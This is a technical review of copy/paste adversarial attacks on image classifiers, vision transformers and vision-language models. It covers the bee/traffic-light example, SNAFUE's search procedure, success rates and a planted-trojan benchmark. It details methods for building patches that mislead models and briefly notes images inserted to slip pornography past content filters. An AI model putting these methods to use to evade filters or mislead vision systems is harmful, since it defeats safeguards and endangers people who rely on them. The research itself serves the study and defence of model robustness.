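# Can vision-language models be fooled by combining images of unrelated objects?

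## What a copy/paste attack is and what the question asks

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. An image classifier that had labelled the original photograph correctly labelled the altered one "fly", with 97% confidence.

This is a copy/paste attack, in which someone inserts a natural image of one object into an image of another so that a model gives an answer that a person would not give. The original picture is the host image, and the inserted piece of ordinary photograph is a natural patch. The host's correct label (here "bee") is the source class. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "fly", that label is the target class.

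Natural patches show real objects, so the same failure could occur in front of a camera without an attacker. People have also used a similar method deliberately, inserting smaller images into pornographic pictures to get them past content filters. Researchers also value the attack because it gives them testable claims about what a classifier has learned. For example, if adding a traffic light to a photograph of a bee makes a classifier label it a fly, anyone can check whether the same thing happens with a few other photographs of bees and traffic lights.

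The demonstrations date from 2019 to 2023 and concern convolutional image classifiers. Newer models have a different design, and many answer questions in sentences instead of picking a label from a list. How far the attack works on them is an open question. The answer depends partly on how each kind of model turns pixels into an output, and partly on what counts as a mistake.

### From picture to answer in four kinds of model

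A convolutional classifier detects patterns in small patches of an image and combines them into larger ones. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image matches the filter's pattern. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps, and after many layers some maps respond to things like fur, wheels or round coloured shapes. ResNet50, the classifier in the bee case, belongs to a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

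To reach a label, these networks average each final feature map into a single number, a step that *Network In Network* (2013) proposed. The score of a class *c* is then a weighted sum of the averages:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k$$

Here $\bar a_k$ is the average of map *k*, and the weights $w_{c,k}$ and the constant $b_c$ are learned in training. The softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. Averaging discards location, which makes the answer less sensitive to where an object sits in the frame. Bee stripes and coloured discs therefore enter the same sum even though they belong to two objects. If "fly" has positive weights on both, its score can exceed that of "bee".

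*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which first cuts an image into squares. An image of *H* by *W* pixels yields *HW/P²* squares if each is *P* pixels wide, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel squares yields 196. The model converts each square into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and adds numbers that encode the square's position. It puts one extra embedding, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In each attention layer, every embedding takes in a weighted sum of information from the others, with weights that the model computes from the embeddings. The model predicts the label using only the class token's embedding after the last layer.

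In a convolutional network, information from opposite corners of an image is combined only after many layers, while attention can combine it in the first layer. It is hard to tell from the design alone whether this helps against a pasted object. The model could keep the pasted patches out of its answer by giving them almost no weight. But the weights within one attention head sum to one, so any weight on the pasted patches leaves less for the host image.

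CLIP, the contrastive image-text model that OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has no fixed list of classes. It pairs an image encoder, which can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, with a text encoder, and both produce embeddings in one shared space. OpenAI trained both encoders on batches of 32,768 images with their captions, so that each image landed near its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch.

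This makes CLIP usable as a "zero-shot" classifier, one that needs no further training on the classes in question. The user writes a sentence for each candidate class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and compares each sentence with the image. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, write the comparison of an image *I* and a text *t* as

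$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert_2\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert_2}$$

where the two *M*s are the encoders. This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The class with the highest similarity wins. To get probabilities, one divides each similarity by a small number τ, the temperature, and applies softmax:

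$$p(c\mid I)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I,t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(I,t_j)/\tau)}$$

The developers let 1/τ rise as high as 100 in training. At that setting, a 0.02 lead in cosine similarity makes one class about 7.4 times as probable as another. An inserted object therefore needs to turn the image embedding only slightly to change which of two close classes ranks first, and a confident wrong answer is poor evidence that the embedding moved far. The answer is also limited to the list of candidates, so "fly" cannot appear if the list holds only "bee" and "traffic light".

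A generative vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. In the typical design, described in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of embeddings, a connector maps these into the language model's word-embedding space, and the language model processes them together with the question. Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses this design. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its encoder is a SigLIP-2 vision transformer, a close relative of CLIP, and its connector is a two-layer network that condenses each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the preceding generation, Qwen 2.5 VL, the image vectors sit in the language model's context just as word embeddings do.

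A vision-language model whose image encoder is derived from CLIP may share CLIP's confusions. But its language model receives many embeddings from different parts of the picture, whereas zero-shot CLIP uses a single summary. It can also reply "a bee with a traffic light pasted over it", which a single-label classifier cannot. Not all vision-language models still use encoders derived from CLIP, either. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point to Kimi K3, whose developers trained the encoder from scratch alongside the language model, and to several models with no separate encoder. In their controlled comparison, encoders trained from scratch did as well as pretrained ones on questions about images. A weakness in CLIP is therefore a reason to test generative models for the same weakness, but it doesn't establish that they have it.

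### Relatives of the attack

The best-known way to fool an image model is a change too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that makes a classifier *f* output a chosen label *l*:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

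The second condition keeps all *m* pixel values in the valid range. Such changes made AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Nobody disputes the correct labels, because the pictures look unchanged to a person. A copy/paste attack, by contrast, makes changes that people can see.

An optimised adversarial patch is also visible, but an algorithm computes its pixels. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, looked for the patch *p* that makes a target class $\hat y$ as probable as possible, on average over many images *x*, locations *l* and transformations *t* such as rotation and scaling:

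$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operator *A* pastes the transformed patch into the image. *Adversarial Patch* describes a test in which one computed patch was printed as a sticker and placed on a table beside a banana. The classifier's answer changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. As a control, a picture of a real toaster was inserted into test images, and it was far less effective than the computed patches. Much of the sticker's effect must therefore come from patterns that real toasters lack, which an attacker limited to natural patches can't use.

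Feature-level adversarial patches fall between computed patches and natural images. Casper and colleagues made them by optimising the internal activations of an image generator. This tends to produce recognisable shapes, whereas optimising individual pixels produces something closer to noise. One patch, designed to make a model classify bees as flies, contained coloured circles, which suggested the traffic light used in the copy/paste attack. Pasting in words, such as a label naming another class, is a separate attack that exploits a model's ability to recognise text.

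Plain occlusion is the hardest related effect to rule out, because an inserted object always covers something. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tried to measure how much it explains. They cut objects out of photographs, moved them in small steps across other photographs, and ran object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and name it. Across 29 images, with a fairly loose standard for matching boxes, the transplanted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5%. Occlusion seems to explain most of the disturbance, but not all of it.

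One of their cases illustrates the remainder. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat", so the visible part of the cat was enough to identify it and the other pixels in the box had caused the error. A careful copy/paste experiment needs a comparable control, such as a blank patch of the same size and in the same place as the pasted object.

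### When a picture has two correct labels

If a traffic light is pasted into a photograph of a bee, a classifier that answers "traffic light" has named an object in the image, but standard scoring would mark it wrong because the photograph is labeled "bee". Most of the experiments on classifiers use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with one official label per image. The same problem already existed there, since some of the unedited photographs show more than one object.

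Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation images and found that 33.3% of them have more than one valid label. The official label usually reflects the search query that retrieved the picture and often does not name the most prominent object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that when annotators were asked for the main object in 2,156 images with several objects, most chose something other than the official label in 650 of them. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of models' supposed errors to missing additional labels.

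Training with one label per image may also help explain why insertions work. Brown and colleagues argued, when explaining their toaster sticker, that a network that must give one label to a scene with several items learns to pick the most salient one. If so, a classifier that labels an image by a conspicuous insertion is doing what its training rewarded.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) proposed fixing this by collecting all the valid labels for an image and accepting any of them. Under this rule "traffic light" is right and "fly" is still wrong. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) set a stricter test for a proposed contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles. An attack counts only if every human judge agrees that the picture unambiguously shows one of the two and the model confidently classifies it as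 the other. A bird with a bicycle pasted beside it should fail that test as ambiguous. A bird with a traffic light pasted beside it could pass if the model confidently labels it "bicycle", which would be clearly wrong because the picture contains no bicycle.

Copy/paste researchers have adopted parts of this. Casper and colleagues count an attack as successful when the network's label differs from that of an oracle such as a person. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a filter that drops any candidate patch if the classifier ranks the target class in its top ten when given the patch alone. This removes most cases in which the patch depicts the target, but because the filter relies on the classifier, it could miss a patch that a person would recognise as the target. The 2021 experiments also included traffic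 lights with a bee pasted in, which were labelled "fly". Casper and colleagues declined to claim that these were adversarial, since mistaking a bee for a fly may be an ordinary confusion between similar classes.

### What counts as being fooled, and what counts as transfer

The bee example is the clearest kind of success because the model answered "fly", which was neither of the two objects in the picture. Much of the evidence on newer models does not measure this kind of success.

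A model can miss an object that is present. When Rosenfeld and colleagues moved an image of an elephant around a picture of a living room, an object detector missed the elephant in many positions, and in some it stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room. Missing an object is an error only if the task was to list every object or to say whether that object is present. It is not an error for a single-label classifier to leave out one of two objects, since it can name only one.

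A model can also report an object that is absent but would suit the scene. In another of their composites, a model labeled part of a cow's foot near a television "remote". Heavy reliance on context could explain both failures, since an elephant does not fit the scene and a remote control is likely to be near a television. Researchers call a mismatch between an object and its scene contextual incongruity. Neither failure requires the model to confuse the features of two objects, which is the usual suspected cause in the bee case.

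Finally, irrelevant content can make a model answer a question wrongly. Suppose someone asks how many chairs are in a room and adds a photograph of a dog in the margin. The dog is a semantic distractor, meaningful content that doesn't change the correct answer. This makes answers easy to score, but a wrong answer is harder to explain, because the model may have identified every object correctly and then miscounted the chairs.

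"Transfer" has two meanings. An example transfers when the same altered image fools a second model. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They altered images to fool one network and fed them to the others, which misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. A method transfers when the same search procedure, rerun on a second model, finds images that fool it. The automated search of Casper and colleagues chooses natural patches using the internal activations of the network under attack, so it has to be rerun for each new network and may produce quite different images.

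If a current vision-language model described the old bee photograph as "a bee and a traffic light", that would show only that one example does not transfer, not that the problem has gone away. Casper's group selected the photograph because it fooled ResNet50, so we should expect it to be less likely to fool any other model, even one with just as many weaknesses of its own.

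## Experiments on convolutional image classifiers

In the earliest of these experiments, in 2018, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects between randomly paired photographs, rather than searching for pairs that would fool a detector. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with objects outlined by people. The researchers shifted each object ten pixels at a time, which typically gave about a thousand test images per pair. Small shifts changed the output of the strongest detector they tried, a version of Faster R-CNN. It missed an elephant added to a living room at many positions and labeled it a chair at one. After they added a keyboard to a picture of hot dogs, it reported a sandwich and a doughnut where it had earlier found a hot dog.

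Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, because it may be unreasonable to expect a detector to cope with an elephant in a living room if it never saw the two together in training. Copying adds no new kind of object to the scene, but the errors continued. In one picture, the detector mistook the partly hidden base of a plant for a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby.

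Some possible causes apply only to detectors. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and discards those that overlap a more confident one. If a pasted object hides part of a chair, the chair's box may vanish, and a box it had suppressed may reappear and suppress another one further away. Classifiers have no boxes, so this can't happen in them. But Rosenfeld and colleagues also suspected that detectors mix in features from pixels outside the object, and classifiers that average over the whole image do the same. They had already corrected the label of a cat misclassified as "zebra" by blanking everything around it. When they filled the area outside its box with random noise, the label changed again, to "dog".

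Position also affects newer detectors that look for whatever a user describes in words. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to photographs of roads. Whether a detector missed an object depended more on its location than on what it was. Even when every added object was a robot, the misses clustered in particular parts of the picture. A missed object is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of object interfere with each other.

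### Attacks designed by hand

The first copy/paste attacks on classifiers came from attempts to see what a network had learned. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. They fed it a million ImageNet photographs and recorded a layer's activations at one randomly chosen position in each. They laid these vectors out on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into cells and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they computed an image that would produce roughly those activations. Together these images form an atlas of what the layer responds to, with fur in one region, water in another and text in a third.

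They also estimated how much each activation contributes to the score $s_c$ of a class *c*:

$$\text{attribution}_c = h_{x,y}\cdot\nabla_{h_{x,y}}\,s_c$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the activation vector at position (*x*, *y*), and the gradient measures how fast the score rises as each activation grows. Comparing the attributions for two classes shows which features the network uses to tell them apart.

One feature that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and also to the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The top label became "great white shark" when the baseball was small and "baseball" when it was larger. Only the first result is clearly a mistake, since the second names something in the picture. The size of the inserted object can therefore determine whether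 a test produces a real error or a defensible answer.

A second attack exploited a feature that supports "steam locomotive". The network apparently also uses this feature to recognise divers' air tanks, which help it tell "scuba diver" from "snorkel". A third attack, which added noodles to a frying pan to get "wok", worked less well. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. If so, the noodle attack has a different cause, because the network is giving too much weight to a real statistical clue rather than confusing noodles with something else.

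Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for each attack on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the source class. The patches changed the label to the target in about 40% of images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. To check that the patches were not just hiding the original object, the researchers compared them with patches of random noise. The high success rates apply only to one network and to pairs of similar classes for which the researchers had used the atlas to find a patch. They noted that many comparisons of classes yield no such patch, and that patches computed by an algorithm work far more reliably.

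Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, introduced the name "copy-paste" for such examples. Their network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs by type of place, and they examined the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. For each unit *n* they marked the set $M_n$ of pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then searched for a description *L* that picks out the same pixels, measuring the match by the overlap of the two sets divided by their union:

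$$\mathrm{IoU}(n,L)=\frac{|M_n\cap L|}{|M_n\cup L|}$$

A description could join up to ten labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one unit's description was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged 31% to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

The layer feeds directly into the class scores, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how strongly the unit supports that class. One unit that supported "clean room", a dust-free laboratory, also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas put an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Three other convolutional networks trained on the same data did not make this mistake. Turning the water of a swimming hole blue, however, changed the answer to "grotto" in several of the networks. Mu and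 Andreas took this as a sign of a bias in the training photographs, which all four networks shared. The igloo edit, which is closer to a copy/paste attack, exploited a quirk of one network.

These descriptions are rough, because even with ten concepts the average overlap was 0.099, where 1 is a perfect match. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also pointed out that the method considers only a unit's highest activations, so it can miss what the unit does at lower activations.

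Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formulas with ordinary phrases. They collected the 15 image regions *E* that activate a unit most and searched for the description *d* that maximises

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)$$

The first term rewards phrases that a person would be likely to use for these regions, and the second penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. Hernandez and colleagues found one unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, which have similar outlines but are otherwise unrelated. The automatic description of this unit left out the cupcakes, the part an attacker would need. They used units of this kind to repeat the attacks of Mu and Andreas and reached similar conclusions, but they built each attack for a single host image, so the experiments do not give a success rate.

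They also deleted units in groups and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet. Deleting units whose descriptions combined very different words reduced accuracy less than deleting units at random. Such units seem to contribute little to ordinary accuracy, so high accuracy is no evidence that a network lacks them.

### From synthetic patches to natural ones

An attacker who starts from a network's units is limited to the errors those units can produce. In 2021, Casper and colleagues instead chose a source class and a target class first, then used an optimisation procedure to find what kind of insertion would make the network classify the source as the target.

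Their main victim was a ResNet50. They took BigGAN, a network that generates images, and looked for a change δ to its internal activations such that the patch it produced would fool the classifier *C*:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

The function *A* generates the patch, applies a random transformation *t* such as blurring or rotation, and pastes it into a host image *x* at a random location *l*. The first loss is small when the classifier gives the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$ a high probability. Because the procedure averages over many hosts, transformations and locations, it favours patches that work in general over patches that work on only one photograph. If all the hosts are images of bees, it finds patches that make the classifier mistake bees in particular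 for the target class.

The second loss controls what the patch looks like. Its full version is

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a)=\lambda_1\,TV(a)+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{fake}}(p)+\lambda_3\,H(q)+\lambda_4\log q_{\text{targ}}$$

where *a* is the patched image, *p* is the patch on its own, *q* is the list of class probabilities that a second classifier gives the patch, and the λs set the importance of each term. *TV* measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term discourages fine-grained noise. The other three are disguise terms. The first of them comes from a network that tells generated images from real ones, and it penalises patches that look fake. *H* is the entropy of *q*, which is low when the second classifier is sure that the patch shows one particular thing. The last term rewards patches to which that classifier gives a low probability of being the target. Together they push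 the patch towards looking like a real object of some class other than the target.

The disguises did not always work. One patch for "pufferfish" looked to Casper and colleagues like a crane, and the network also classified it as a crane at full size. But the crane's colours and pattern somewhat resembled a pufferfish's, and in a small patch these might stand out more than the bird. The same doubt applies to natural patches, because what a patch depicts can depend on its size.

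Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms when they designed copy/paste attacks. They generated synthetic patches for a source and a target class, looked for motifs that resembled real objects, and found photographs of those objects. They limited most attacks to ten natural patches, which they pasted into 50 host images of the source class. The synthetic patches led them to the traffic light for the bees, and also to the idea of adding something blue to an Indian elephant to get "African elephant".

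The network gave "bee" a confidence of only 55% on the original bee photograph, before the traffic light raised "fly" to 97%, which suggests that the photograph was already hard to classify. The other published examples also favour the attack, because for each attack Casper and colleagues showed the six host images, out of 50, on which confidence in the target class rose most. The examples therefore show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

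Casper and colleagues offer some evidence that the combination matters. For comparison, they generated images that maximise the score for "fly" with no bee present, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. Someone studying only what the network associates with flies would probably not have thought to use a traffic light.

They also tested whether patches still work when printed. They made 100 more synthetic patches, this time with the disguise terms, then printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network had labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, so the printed patches kept more than half the effect they had in digital images. The standard deviation was 0.318, so the patches fooled the network thoroughly in some photographs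 and hardly at all in others. Because the printed patches were synthetic, this result does not show that two real objects side by side would have the same effect.

As another baseline, Casper and colleagues pasted ordinary pictures of a randomly chosen target class into random host images. Mean confidence in the target was 0.0024, or 0.0018 when they cut the patches from the centre of such pictures. An even spread over the 1,000 classes would give each 0.001, so a small picture of the target had almost no effect in an unrelated host image.

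### SNAFUE, an automatic search

Having a person look for motifs is slow, and the person's expectations affect what they find. In 2022 Casper and colleagues automated the step with a method they named SNAFUE, for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". Its victim was a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For one source class and one target class, the search runs as follows:

1. It trains 30 feature-level adversarial patches and keeps the ten that fool the network best.
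2. It passes these ten and 265,457 ordinary images through the victim and records the activations just before the class scores. These are the averages $\bar a_k$ of the final feature maps, and they serve as each image's embedding.
3. It gives more weight to features that the ten synthetic patches have in common. If feature *k* has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ across them, its weight is $\max(0,\,1-\sigma_k/\mu_k)$.
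4. It computes the cosine similarity between every ordinary image and every synthetic patch. It takes the 300 ordinary images closest to any of the synthetic ones, leaving out those for which the victim ranks the target class in its top ten.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random locations into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise the victim's confidence in the target most.

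The ordinary images came from ImageNet's validation set and from collections of small pictures, textures and surfaces. Casper and colleagues also scaled each synthetic patch's embedding by how well the patch had worked. But cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so going by the published description, the scaling only eliminates the weakest of the ten patches, whose weight is zero.

The embeddings reduce the computation needed for the search. Pasting every candidate into 50 photographs would take more than 13 million runs of the network for each attack, whereas testing only 300 candidates takes 15,000. The ordinary images need to be embedded only once. However, the search can find only patches whose activations resemble those of the synthetic ones. Casper and colleagues noticed that making more synthetic patches hardly improved the results, probably because the patches were so alike.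 They warned that this similarity could cause the search to miss other weaknesses between the same two classes.

They scored a patch by its success rate:

$$\text{success rate}=\Pr(\text{target}\mid\text{with patch})-\Pr(\text{target}\mid\text{without patch})$$

If a network classifies 4% of untouched photocopier images as "printer" and 60% of patched ones, the patch has a success rate of 56%. Subtracting the 4% removes mistakes that the network would have made without the patch.

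### How often natural patches succeed

Casper and colleagues first used SNAFUE to rerun, on a ResNet18, the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of: three from Carter and colleagues, three from Hernandez and colleagues and three from their own 2021 work. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, and in most cases the patches showed features like the ones people had found by hand. Three of the earlier attacks had targeted a ResNet18, while the other six had targeted InceptionV1 or a ResNet50. SNAFUE therefore reproduced those six confusions in a different network, although we cannot tell from this whether the original pictures would have fooled it.

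They then ran a large search, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. In a separate test, they paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine" and "street sign". They chose clothing because it appears in photographs of people, and a car's vision system that misses a pedestrian is dangerous.

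| Test | Patches | At least 50% successful |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all patches from SNAFUE | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Similar classes, best patch for each pair | 5,000 | 963 (19%) |
| Similar classes, control patches cut from pictures of the target class | same screening ratio | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, all patches from SNAFUE | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

Many of the successful patches are easy to describe. Patches showing cats made the network label photocopiers "printer" and envelopes "carton", and patches showing young children made it label tandem bicycles "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attributed the envelope and tandem cases to biases in the training photographs. They attributed others, such as black and white birds that produced "killer whale" and red or orange cars that produced "fiddler crab", to the way the network represents images. This division is plausible, but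 they did not test it, for example by retraining a network on photographs without the supposed bias.

In nearly all of these cases, the inserted object is unrelated to the host, but the wrong answer is close to the correct one. For example, a photocopier is classified as a printer and a bee as a fly. An unrelated insertion seems able to change a classifier's answer to a similar class, but changing it to a distant class is much harder. In the clothing test, ordinary photographs almost never did this reliably, although synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the images.

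Two of the published figures sound alarming because they count a pair as a success if at least one patch worked on at least one image. This happened for 87 of the 100 clothing and traffic pairs and for all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs. But each pair had ten patches and 50 host images, which gave it 500 chances to succeed. The figures show that isolated failures are common, but not that anyone could produce one on demand with a given photograph.

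### What the control and the filter exclude

Control patches that simply showed the target class succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the patches of other things that SNAFUE selected. The control rate should be read as a measure of how hard the task is, since even adding part of an actual printer to a picture of a photocopier seldom makes the network answer "printer". By that standard, SNAFUE's patches did about two thirds as well. A control success is also less clearly a mistake by the network, because part of a printer really is in the picture.

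The control also shows how much the results depend on the set-up. In the 2021 experiments, pictures of the target class had almost no effect. The later test used similar classes, kept only the best patches after screening, and covered about 15% of the image instead of 6%. Any of these changes could explain part of the difference, so a success rate means little without these details.

Some patches may have succeeded because they covered part of the host. A patch that hides 15% of a photocopier might hide just the part that distinguishes it from a printer. Carter and colleagues had compared their patches with random noise for this reason, but the control patches for SNAFUE contained real content from the target class, so they don't isolate the effect of occlusion. Occlusion probably doesn't explain all the successes, because the patches were all the same size and yet the best ones for a given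 pair often showed the same thing, such as cats. If only the covered area mattered, cats would do no better than anything else. Testing noise patches of the same size, and randomly chosen photographs put through the same screening, would show how much of the 6.9% comes from the content that the search selects.

The rates are probably slightly too high, because SNAFUE appears to choose its ten patches using the same 50 photographs it then scores them on. A patch that does well on those photographs by chance is more likely to be chosen, and its score will be inflated. The control was screened just as strictly, so the comparison between 6.9% and 10.4% should still be fair.

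The filter in step 4 is meant to exclude pictures of the target. It supports the claim that the combination causes the error, because the target is not among the victim's top ten classes for the patch alone but becomes its top class once the patch is inserted into the host. However, when Casper and colleagues searched for patches that would make the victim classify hippopotamuses as "Indian elephant", pictures of African elephants passed the filter. A person would say that the combined image contains an elephant, so "Indian elephant" is a much smaller mistake there than for a hippopotamus beside a cat.

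The filter also does not establish that a person would classify the images correctly. Some of the similar classes are hard for people to tell apart too. One attack caused redbones to be classified as vizslas, and both are reddish-brown dogs. Its patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. They did not ask people to label the patched images, so the 3,451 successes are an upper limit on the number of copy/paste attacks in the strict sense.

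### Searching for planted flaws

A search for a network's weaknesses may miss some, and an ordinary network comes with no list of them to check the results against. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted the weaknesses themselves, retraining a ResNet50 on partly mislabelled data until it had learned 12 false associations, known as trojans. Four were triggered by a small inserted picture. For example, a strawberry placed on an image of a red wolf changed the network's label to "goose". Another four were triggered by an object that occurs naturally in a photograph, such as a fork, which produced the label "cicada". The other four were triggered by a visual style, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image.

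They then tested how well nine tools, including SNAFUE and two versions of the feature-level patch method, revealed the triggers. For each tool, 100 people viewed the ten images it produced for each trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. SNAFUE and the feature-level patches were among the best, but people did not identify the trigger more than half the time with any tool. No tool worked in general for the style trojans.

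Casper and colleagues also put the true triggers of the four inserted-picture trojans among SNAFUE's candidates. These triggers had success rates above 90%, but the search returned the trigger in its final ten in only two of the four cases. If SNAFUE can overlook patches this effective, then the clothing and traffic result, a single success in 1,000, partly reflects the limits of the search, and there may be effective natural patches that it did not find.

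The planted-flaw test is imperfect because trojans tend to be stronger than the associations a network picks up by accident, which makes them easier to find. People can also choose correctly from eight options when the images look only slightly more like the right answer than like the others.

A competition on the same benchmark ran from September 2023 to March 2024, and the record to beat was a success rate of 49%. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a new version of the feature-level patch method, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Entrants could also look for four secret trojans whose triggers were natural objects. Yun and colleagues found all four, as did an entrant with a method called TextCAVs, while the entrant who used SNAFUE found one. Each method had only one entry, so the entrants' skill may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap fits the earlier evidence that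 synthetic patches expose more of a network's weaknesses than ordinary photographs do. Both the benchmark and the competition used convolutional networks, so neither tested whether SNAFUE would find such patches for a vision transformer.

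## Experiments on vision transformers and larger image encoders

A direct test would search for natural patches that fool a large vision transformer, count how often they work, and have people label the same images. None of the studies below ran such a test, although one may exist. Some removed, damaged or merged parts of images without aiming for a particular error. Others used patterns that an algorithm computed to fool a model.

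Their results still bear on whether inserted content affects transformers less than convolutional networks, and large models less than small ones. Vision transformers have names such as ViT-B/16, where B is the model's size and 16 is the width in pixels of the squares it divides an image into. A base (B) model has about 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large (L) one has more than 300 million. Huge (H) and giant (G) models are bigger still. ResNet50, the usual convolutional network in these comparisons, has about 25 million.

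### Patches made to fool several networks at once

In one experiment in 2021, Casper and colleagues optimised feature-level patches against seven networks together: AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet121, a vision transformer, and two ResNet50s trained to resist small pixel changes. They used the vision transformer only to help make the patches, which they then tested on an ordinary ResNet50 that they had not used in the optimisation.

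Many of the patches failed, but a "sizable fraction" gave the target class a mean confidence above 0.1 on random images, compared with 0.0024 for small pictures of the target. A mean of 0.1 is still modest, since the target class can then have most of the confidence in at most a fifth of the images. Casper and colleagues gave no overall success rate and showed only the best five of 64 attempts. The experiment shows that some synthetic patches transfer to an unseen network. However, that network was convolutional and shared its architecture with two of the seven networks used to make the patches, so the result doesn't show how easily a transformer is fooled.

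### Missing and damaged squares

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares each and turned a random selection black. With half the squares black, ResNet50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly with nine tenths of the squares black.

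The transformers kept their advantage when Naseer and colleagues shifted the black squares out of alignment with the transformers' grid, but the shift hurt the largest model, ViT-L, noticeably more than the others. The gap between the transformers and ResNet50 also narrowed when the missing pieces were large blocks, which are closer to what a pasted object covers.

In another test, the researchers shrank each photograph to 128 pixels across and put it in a corner of a black frame 224 pixels across. ResNet50 classified about 5% of these images correctly. Three DeiT models, from smallest to largest, scored about 51%, 63% and 69%. The larger DeiT models did better, but larger models are usually more accurate on unedited photographs too.

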